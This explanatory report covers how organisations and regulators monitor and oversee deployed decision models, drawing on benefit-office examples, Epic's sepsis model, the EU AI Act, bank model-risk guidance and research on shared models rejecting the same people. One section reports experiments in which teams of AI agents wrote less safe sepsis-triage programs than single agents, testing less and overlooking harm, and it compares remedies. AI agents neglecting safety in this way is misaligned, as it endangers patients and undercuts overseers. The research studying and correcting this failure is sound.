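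To detect small, lasting increases, the office can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up excesses that would each look harmless. For the group of 100, staff could start at zero, add each week's number of flags minus nine, never let the total fall below zero, and investigate when it reaches 12. Suppose the model flags 11, 12, 10, 13 and 12 people in successive weeks. The weekly chart raises no alarm because no week reaches 15 flags. The running totals are 2, 5, 6, 10 and 13, so the CUSUM chart raises an alarm in the fifth week.

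A measure on a single chart will cross a three-deviation limit by chance about once in 370 weeks, so an office with 40 charts should expect a false alarm about every nine weeks. False alarms may be more frequent in practice, because the formula assumes that applications are independent. If many people apply after the same rent rise, the flag rate will vary more than the formula predicts, and the office should base its limits on how much the rate varied in past weeks.

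The office should also monitor the inputs, such as the share of applications with no income figure, and the full range of scores. Banks often measure changes in scores with the population stability index. For each band of scores, they multiply the change in its share of cases by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then add up the results. A common rule of thumb treats a total below 0.1 as harmless. Suppose the share of applications scoring under 40 falls from 60% to 50%, while the share scoring 40 to 69 rises from 33% to 38% and the share scoring 70 or more rises from 7% to 12%. The index is only 0.05, although the number of people flagged is now far above the control chart's limit. An office that relied on the index alone would miss this increase, which is the change that matters most to applicants.

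### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose the flag rate reaches 12% one week. Staff can rerun the model on 200 applications from the previous month's log. With a language model, they have to run each application several times. If the scores differ from the logged ones, someone has changed the model or its settings. If the scores match, the difference must be in the new applications, and staff can compare their inputs with last month's. A jump in missing income figures from 2% to 20% suggests a broken data link, while a surge of applications from one district suggests that different people are applying. If neither the model nor the inputs have changed, the alarm was probably due to chance.

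The remedy depends on the cause. Staff can repair a broken data link, and they can undo a bad update by restoring the previous version. Restoring it won't help if the applicants have changed, because the previous version was also trained on data from earlier applicants. The office may then have to retrain the model or stop using it.

### Why outcomes mislead

The flag rate doesn't show whether the flags are right. The office needs outcomes to check that, and these often arrive late. An appeal may take six months. Nobody can fully check a score that predicts arrests within three years until three years have passed, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

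Recorded outcomes are also selective if investigators open only flagged files. The main remedy is to check a random sample of the others. Suppose the office checks 50 unflagged applications a week for 12 weeks and finds errors in 24 of the 600. At that 4% rate, there would be about 450 missed errors among all 11,160 unflagged applications. Over the same period, the model flags 840 applications, and investigators confirm 336 errors. The model therefore finds about 336 of 780 errors, or 43%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be from about 34% to 53%. The checks take staff time and intrude on people whom nobody suspects, so the office should keep them light and continue paying the benefit during them.

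Finally, a decision can change the outcome that the model predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, examine this problem in hospitals, where the more harm a model helps doctors prevent, the worse it appears to perform. Suppose a model alerts doctors to 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would have a heart attack without treatment. The doctors treat them and prevent 20 of the heart attacks. The records then show that only 20% of the alerts were right, although the true figure is 40%. Ansari and colleagues correct for this as follows:

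true share of alerts that are right = observed share − (model's effect on the overall rate of harm ÷ share of patients with an alert)

The model prevented 20 heart attacks among 1,000 patients, so its effect is −0.02. A tenth of the patients had an alert, so the corrected share of alerts that were right is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. In the researchers' simulations, the uncorrected share was about 65% too low when the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, although the model had not changed. A hospital that trusted the uncorrected share might stop using a useful model.

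It is hard to find out how many heart attacks the doctors prevented. A hospital could withhold the alerts for randomly chosen patients and compare outcomes, but this is hard to defend once doctors rely on the tool. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's effect from patient records. Their method works only if the records contain every important factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can verify. They have tested it only in simulations of yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. The share of patients without an alert who come to no harm needs no correction, as long as the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

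The benefit office has the same problem if it sends a letter with every flag. If an applicant corrects a mistake before the investigator opens the file, a correct flag will look false. The investigator should therefore judge the application as it stood when the model scored it, which is another reason to log the inputs.

### The Epic sepsis model

A control chart detects change, so it can't reveal that a model was poor from the first day. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared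 with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The article says these results differ from Epic's partly because Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset from when staff intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such a test by flagging cases that doctors have already recognized. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

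The result also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that later tests of the same model produced figures from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital could therefore learn little from a good result elsewhere.

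Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the first version ran silently in the background:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% of the time | 82–92% of the time |
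| Share of alerts that are right, if the model finds 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better in all four systems, but at least 74% of its alerts were still false. To find 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

Live alerts may have made the second version look better than it is. The researchers defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered laboratory cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. But sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study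 did not measure whether the second version saves lives, so that remains unknown.

### How many organisations monitor their systems

The best figures on monitoring come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch. Only 58% said they did so for all or most models, and 18% didn't know. The 18% is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health technology.

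*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, says by contrast that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both accounts may be right, because a hospital that checked its models only once after launch could truthfully answer yes to the survey, and only about half of the invited hospitals responded. Manufacturers seem to plan for monitoring less often. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for surveillance after launch.

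There is less evidence on how quickly models deteriorate. A model for diagnosing COVID-19 ranked patients correctly about 70% of the time over 19 weeks of use, but the figure varied from 66% to 74% between periods, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026). A hospital that tested the model only once could have got a result anywhere in that range.

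Monitoring is harder still for systems that write text, which have no simple flag rate to chart. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used such systems in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring with officials and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on these workshops and 87 papers, and concludes that the field still lacks agreed terms and proven methods. The practical problems it lists include detecting drift and keeping logs across many separate computer systems. The experts had not settled how often to monitor, or how much of the monitoring people should do themselves.

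### Complaints, incidents and the EU's duties

Complaints can reveal faults that no chart tracks, but only if somebody looks for patterns. Robodebt's managers corrected individual debts after tribunal rulings but did not change the method that produced them. The benefit office could sort complaints and successful appeals by cause, and open an investigation whenever three in a month share a cause. If three cleaners successfully challenged the closing of their claims in one month, the investigation would lead staff to the calendar-month rule.

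Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Act originally called for a binding template for these plans. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, that the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027. The change should give suppliers more freedom to fit the plan to the system, but it may make plans harder to compare.

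The organisations that use the systems hold much of the necessary information. They must also monitor the systems and report relevant findings to the supplier. If they have reason to believe that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread incident or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The 2026 amendments left Article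 73 unchanged but redirected some reports. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model will report to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, appears to list 2 August 2026 as the start date for the monitoring and incident rules. These rules can have little effect until the main duties for high-risk systems begin.

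An incident report can show how a failure happened, including steps outside the model such as a letter sent to an old address, but not how common the failure is. Suppose one supplier reports 12 incidents in 600,000 decisions and another reports 3 in 50,000. The first has four times as many incidents but a third of the rate, and a regulator that sees only the reports can't calculate either rate. A supplier that looks hard for incidents will also report more of them than one that doesn't.

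Incident reports also tend to miss harm that is visible only in statistics. When the Epic model misses a case of sepsis, the doctor may see an ordinary late diagnosis and have no reason to blame the software. The researchers found the problem by comparing alerts with diagnoses over thousands of hospital stays. Incident reports therefore work better as a supplement to routine measurement than as a replacement for it.

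### Making it possible to stop

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". The benefit office has to decide what that state is. If it switches off the payment program along with the model, nobody receives rent money. A safer design would stop the flags and let payments continue.

As in a trial, one named person needs the authority to do this. The office should also name a deputy, give both people the necessary passwords, and let them act without a meeting. It should also promise not to penalise anyone who stops the system in good faith and turns out to be wrong. (In a large organisation, a central team may have the power to stop models too.)

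The office should also set its limits in advance, as it did for the trial. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with a quarterly review. Under this plan, the hospital must revalidate the model if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%, or if the model ranks patients correctly less than 72% of the time. The benefit office could decide to investigate whenever the weekly flag rate exceeds 9.4%, and to stop the flags at once if the rate exceeds 20% on any day with at least 100 applications.

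An automatic stop suits faults that staff can confirm quickly, such as missing data. An automatic stop based on outcome figures is riskier, because a model that prevents harm can appear to be failing. A person should examine those figures first, but with a deadline, so that the investigation doesn't become a reason to keep a harmful system running.

No one will stop a system if there is nothing to replace it. Suppose investigators spend half an hour on each flagged file, or 35 hours a week for 70 files. Checking all 1,000 applications by hand would take 500 hours, so the office can't return to fully manual work. It could check 70 applications chosen at random and pay the rest. Investigators would find fewer errors, but the office could keep this up for months with the same staff. It should practise the switch once or twice a year, because new employees may never have worked without the model.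 Organisations can also grow dependent on a model. When four health systems tested the second version of Epic's model, Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but could not, because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

Stopping the system protects future applicants but does not help people it has already harmed. If a faulty version ran for five weeks, staff can run the previous version on the 5,000 logged applications to find the people whom only the faulty version flagged. They should contact these people first, without waiting for complaints. The office then has to pay what it owes, cancel any penalties, and send corrections to anyone who received the wrong result, such as a debt collector. If the fault lies in a language model whose answers vary, a second run may not reproduce the original mistakes, so staff should review every unfavourable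 decision from those weeks.

### Treating updates as new risks

An update can fix one fault and introduce another. The office should count any change that could alter decisions as an update, including a new threshold, a redesigned form or different instructions to a language model. Each update needs a new test on old files and another silent run. After switching, the office can keep the old model running in the background, as the hospitals did with Epic's first version. Staff can then compare the two models on the same people and return to the old one if necessary.

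The office also needs to recalculate the control chart's limits for the new version. If the new version normally flags 8.5% of applications and the office has accepted this, the old limit of 9.4% will cause a false alarm about one week in seven. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. But the office should recalculate the limits only after checking why the rate rose, or it could treat a fault as normal.

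Retesting everything after each small change is expensive. For medical devices, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* notes that US, Canadian and UK regulators have agreed on five guiding principles for such plans. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the supplier planned and assessed in advance do not require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. These arrangements work best for narrow changes, such as retraining the same model on newer data, because a supplier can hardly specify in advance how a completely new language model will behave.

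Refusing updates is risky too. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its improved sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

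## Central oversight of models within an organisation

An office that monitors its own model well can still miss a fault that it shares with other offices. Suppose five city departments each uphold two appeals in a month from people paid every four weeks. If every department waits for three appeals with the same cause before investigating, as the housing-benefit office does, all five will correct the individual cases without investigating further. Someone who saw all ten appeals would look for a common cause, and might find that the departments had bought the same faulty rule from one supplier.

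Under central oversight, one body has this wider view. It supervises many models, sets common standards for them and, in the strong form of oversight, can stop them. Banks have the most developed version because US regulators have published detailed guidance on it since 2011.

### What a central team can see

Suppose the city's central team lists four systems in an inventory:

| System | Owner | Main inputs | Supplier | Last independent test |
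|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing-benefit score | Benefit office | Income register, application form | A | Four months ago |
| Tax arrears score | Tax office | Income register, payment history | A | Never |
| Priority list for home visits | Social services | Both scores above | City staff | Last year |
| Letter program | Nobody | Address register | B | Never |

An error in the income register affects the first two systems directly and the third through them. A household with one wrong income figure could get two high scores, and a social worker might take the second as confirmation of the first. If supplier A updates its software, two departments need to retest at once, and social services should check whether its list has changed too. The letter program has no owner, so nobody would investigate if it kept using old addresses.

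A central team can also find old components inside new systems. When Dutch municipalities phased out their welfare fraud scorecard, which was a spreadsheet, some kept using other software that contained it. An inventory of each system's parts would have shown where the scorecard was still in use.

### The central team's tasks

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, describes these tasks for banks. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

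The team starts with the inventory, which under SR 11-7 covers models in use, in development and recently retired. For each model, the inventory lists the purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs (including other models), responsible people, and dates of past and planned tests. Departments may keep their own lists, but one party must maintain the list for the whole organisation. The team shouldn't rely only on what departments report, because staff may not think of a spreadsheet as a model. Supplier invoices are a useful second source.

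Next, the team ranks the systems by risk, because it can't examine them all equally closely. Suppose the city has 40 systems, each of which changes twice a year, and a full test takes one person six weeks. Fully testing every change would take 480 weeks of work a year, but three testers who each work 45 weeks have only 135. If they fully test each change to the eight riskiest systems and spend half a week on each change to the others, they need 128 weeks.

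Banks rank models largely by what an error could cost the bank, which is the wrong measure for a benefit office. A model that wrongly stops payments of €600 a month to 50 households saves the city €30,000 a month until someone notices the error, so it might look harmless on a purely financial ranking. The city should rank systems by how badly they could hurt people, how many people they affect, and whether staff can undo the damage.

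The third task is independent validation, which means testing by people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval. They examine whether the design makes sense, compare predictions with what happened, and check that small changes to the inputs don't cause large changes in the result. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the validators can still run these tests on the organisation's own cases.

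The team then approves the model, approves it with limits, or rejects it. SR 11-7 allows temporary exceptions if a bank cannot finish validation in time. These should come with limits on use and a deadline, since an exception without a deadline can last for years.

Once models are in use, monitoring them all in the same way lets the team compare them. SR 11-7 calls for a review of each model at least once a year and an analysis of staff overrides. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. In the benefit office, the team could use investigators' corrections to judge whether the model needs revision.

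Finally, the central team needs the authority to restrict or stop a model, with alarm limits and a fallback agreed in advance. The local owner should be able to stop it too, but may be reluctant to after promising savings from the system. The local owner also can't stop the same supplier's model in other departments.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC define as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the system has the wrong incentives. A lawyer who can't understand the test results lacks the competence to question them. If a manager can launch the system despite a validator's critical report, the validator lacks influence.

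JPMorgan Chase's trading loss of about $6 billion in 2012, a year after the guidance appeared, shows that competent reviewers can still lack influence. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report attributed the loss partly to a spreadsheet formula error that lowered the trading office's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. An internal group had reviewed the model and found the spreadsheets error-prone, but the bank never automated the calculation.

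### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is also known as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions. The main differences are:

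| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets over $30 billion |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those based on mathematical theories alone |
| Validation | By people with no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
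| Review | At least once a year | Frequency varies |
| Firm-wide inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance also keeps the principle of effective challenge, and the people who carry it out still need enough expertise, independence and standing to get models changed.

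The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It also excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit-scoring model but not a language model that processes the same loan application. It would probably also exclude Robodebt's averaging, because that only divided one number by another. Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes.

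The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issued with the guidance, presents the change as a way to fit oversight to each bank's size and risks. Orrick adds that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules were poorly suited to language models, but objects that the regulators removed them without a replacement. This objection seems right for agents that pass work to each other, because an error by the first can affect every later decision.

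Regulators have since filled part of the gap. According to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), they began asking banks about AI in routine examinations in June 2026. The OCC (2026) has also written a framework for examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", including AI agents. The framework covers credit decisions, and its topics include risk tiers, accountability and independent challenge. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators' umbrella group published its own examination questions in September.

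### Whether central oversight reduces failures

A bank that validates all 300 of its models on time has shown compliance, but to show that oversight works it would need evidence that models fail less often, or do less damage, than they would without oversight. No published study seems to have measured this effect directly.

Simple counts of faults would be misleading, as they are with incident reports, because a new central team looks harder for them. The city might record 4 faults in the year before the team starts and 12 in the year after, even if the models have improved. The city would learn more by counting the people each fault harmed before someone corrected it.

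The closest evidence concerns banks' risk management in general. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with assets of at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above the size limits with banks just below. It measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, and by its average return on the worst 5% of days.

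The committees had no effect on risk. The first comparison found weak evidence that chief risk officers increased risk, and the second found that they had no effect. There was strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, so a bank that only compared its figures before and after could have wrongly credited its new risk officer with the fall.

An earlier study by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that banks with stronger and more independent risk management took less risk. The two results are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong risk management was, whereas the later study tested whether the required committee and officer made a difference. Neither study tested model validation, and share prices also contain almost no information about wrongly refused loan applicants.

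Appointing someone to control risk may make others less careful. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) describes how banks appointed chief risk officers and then greatly expanded their holdings of new, untested derivatives. One suggested reason is that trading desk managers policed themselves less once an expert was responsible for controlling risk. Another is that the risk officers favoured derivatives because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk.

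### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers can change who is responsible for safety in a team of AI agents while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do in a bank. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams could behave less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause and tested remedies.

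In the main experiment, one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic, wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To catch 95% of them, the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

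With three of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program, by 35 to 59 percentage points. With the other two models, the gap was about 1 and 5 points. The researchers then changed how the teams worked:

| Change | Effect on the sepsis gap |
|---|---|
| Agents or the manager review each programmer's work | Did not close it |
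| Every programmer is responsible for the whole system's safety | Did not close it |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
| All agents share a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Helped a little, inconsistently |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three models, unevenly with two |
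| Safety lead and specification together | Closed it reliably |

Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. They also accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit, but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably worked by making agents more cautious. This analysis can't prove causation, because the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random and relied on another language model to identify them in the transcripts.

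The remedies also helped on other tasks, though less clearly. When teams built a news recommender, combining the remedies nearly closed the gap for four models but only partly closed it for the fifth. The model with the largest gap on the sepsis task had the smallest gap on this one, so an organisation can't assume that a team safe on one task will be safe on another. In a test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams running on one older model above the single agent's.

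The results apply only partly to human organisations. The tenant whose claim closed after a letter went to her old address was also harmed by a process in which each part did its own job, and someone responsible for the whole process might have prevented the harm. The safety lead could repair any file, whereas programmers who reported concerns to the manager had to wait for a decision. This suggests that a central team that can only write reports would have to wait in much the same way.

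But the agents had no careers, budgets or rivalries, and all worked towards the same goal. Each safety lead looked after one project rather than 40 models, and the teams did not work together long enough to grow complacent, as Dobbin suggests the trading managers did. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for giving one person power over a whole system than for having a central team oversee many systems. A large organisation could test safety leads itself by introducing them in half of its departments, chosen by lottery.

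### The case against a central team

A central team knows less about daily work than local staff do. A validator may not know that many local cleaners are paid every four weeks, while any benefit clerk does. Central approval also takes time, and correcting a harmful rule may require it. If testing the correction takes six weeks, the harmful rule stays in use during that time unless the team allows emergency repairs. Local managers may also stop checking their systems because they assume the central team has done it, while the central team assumes the managers know their own systems.

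Central oversight also risks a shared blind spot. Suppose the same fault is present in five departments' systems. If each department has its own reviewer, and each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of missing the fault, it will remain in 1.5 systems on average. A more expert central team that misses it only 10% of the time reduces the average to 0.5. But the chance that nobody finds the fault rises from 0.2% to 10%, because one mistake by the central team leaves all five systems faulty. Separate reviewers could therefore do better if the departments share their findings.

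Most organisations will want to combine central and local management of their models. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* asked 12 experts whether one function should manage responsible AI, and 11 favoured a combination. This is professional opinion and doesn't show that combining the two reduces failures, but SR 11-7 divides the work in a similar way. Business units own their models and answer for the results, control staff organise validation and can restrict use, and internal auditors check both.

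In the city, the central team would set the standards, keep the inventory and validate the riskiest systems. The benefit office would check its own data, watch its own charts and make urgent repairs, then report them within a day or two. This division of work reduces the delay and uses local knowledge. Responsibility stays clear only if the inventory names one owner for each system and for each process that links several systems.

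The mixture does less to reduce shared blind spots. The city could have an outside reviewer test a few approved systems each year with different methods, or let departments add their own fairness measures to the common ones. The scope of oversight is also hard to set. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that a team responsible for every use of AI may become a bottleneck, while one responsible only for recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere. The second kind of team could easily miss the fixed rule that closes the cleaner's claim.

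### Signs of a working central function

Organisations can have all the right committees and still fail. American Banker points out that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a risk committee. An auditor or journalist who can see some of the organisation's records could check the following:

- **Changed decisions.** SR 11-7 treats a pattern of models changed after validation as evidence of influence. If the team has approved 60 models out of 60 without conditions, the outsider should ask for the first drafts of some validation reports. They may show that owners fixed problems before approval, or that nobody raised any.
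- **A complete inventory.** The outsider can pick ten software invoices at random and look for those systems on the list. If the inventory omits one system in five, this has an 89% chance of revealing at least one gap.
- **Named owners.** Someone should be able to name the person responsible for any system straight away. A committee's name is not enough.
- **Old exceptions.** Temporary approvals that have passed their deadlines, and serious findings that have stayed open for a year, suggest that owners can ignore the team.
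- **Validators' pay and reporting lines.** The person who promised savings from a model should not decide the bonus of the person who tests it.
- **Use of the power to stop.** The team should have a record of a real stop or a practice run, with the time it took. If it has never stopped anything, the outsider can ask which manager would have to agree first.

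## Central oversight by governments and regulators

A central team in one city can find a faulty rule that five of its departments bought from the same supplier, but it can't tell that 30 other cities bought it too. Similarly, an employer that tests its own hiring software can't see whether other employers reject the same people. Finding such patterns takes information from many organisations, which is a strong argument for oversight by governments and regulators.

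*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Ten excellent candidates apply for jobs at the same three companies. Each company wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20%. If the companies use different models, they may reject six different people, each of whom still has a chance at the other two companies. If they all use the same model, all three reject the same two people, who get no job offers. Each company's own tests show a 20% error rate in both cases.

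Those two people have experienced systemic rejection, which means that every organisation to which a person applies rejects that person. It becomes more likely under algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or similar algorithms by many organisations. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the overlap with a ratio, where r₁ to rₖ are the rejection rates of k organisations:

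share of people whom all k organisations reject / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Independent decisions would give a ratio of about 1. In the example with a shared model, the ratio is 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 25. A high ratio does not prove that anything is wrong, since every law firm should reject a lawyer who hasn't passed the bar exam.

### Measurements of systemic rejection

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff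 from random people in the pymetrics database. The models advised against 42% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those applications further.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumption. In their own comparison, the researchers used the actual rejection rate of each position and also found, for every number of applications, that more people were rejected from all their positions than independent decisions would produce.

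This is partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect nearly a year of applications. Some employers also shared a model, although few people applied to two of those employers.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people usually apply for related jobs. When the researchers simulated this, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

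The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so it is hard to say how much of the overlap was unjustified. They compared their results with an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, systemic rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. But Kline's team made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removed an ordinary reason for employers to agree. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the effect of the shared supplier.

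Toups and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the tone of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the errors it corrected were on cases that both rivals had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Human experts can also fail on the same cases. When the researchers compared dermatologists with models that assess skin images, the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did.

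A regulator can't judge the risk that many systems will fail the same people just by counting suppliers. In experiments, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that training models on shared data reliably made them fail the same people more often, while building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors.

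In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each company interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 companies ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But all the companies had the same job description, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable.

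### Whether shared models leave more people out

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even when employers share a ranking, an applicant rejected by one can still be hired by another, because the runner-up for one job may be the best remaining candidate for the next. They add that discrimination might be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm than in many.

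This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed, but a benefit office has to pay everyone who qualifies. Suppose 10,000 eligible people each apply for three benefits from three different offices, and each office wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the offices make independent mistakes, only one or two people lose all three benefits. If they share a model that makes the same mistakes each time, 500 people lose all three. There are 1,500 wrong rejections in both cases, but a household can usually cope better with losing one benefit than with losing all three.

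Shared models may also make worse decisions overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that this can happen even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate one for each organisation on its own. If all employers use an algorithm that underrates a good candidate, no employer's separate judgment can correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan partly accept this objection, but answer that one algorithm could combine the judgments of many, though they are unsure whether this would be practical.

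### California's inventory

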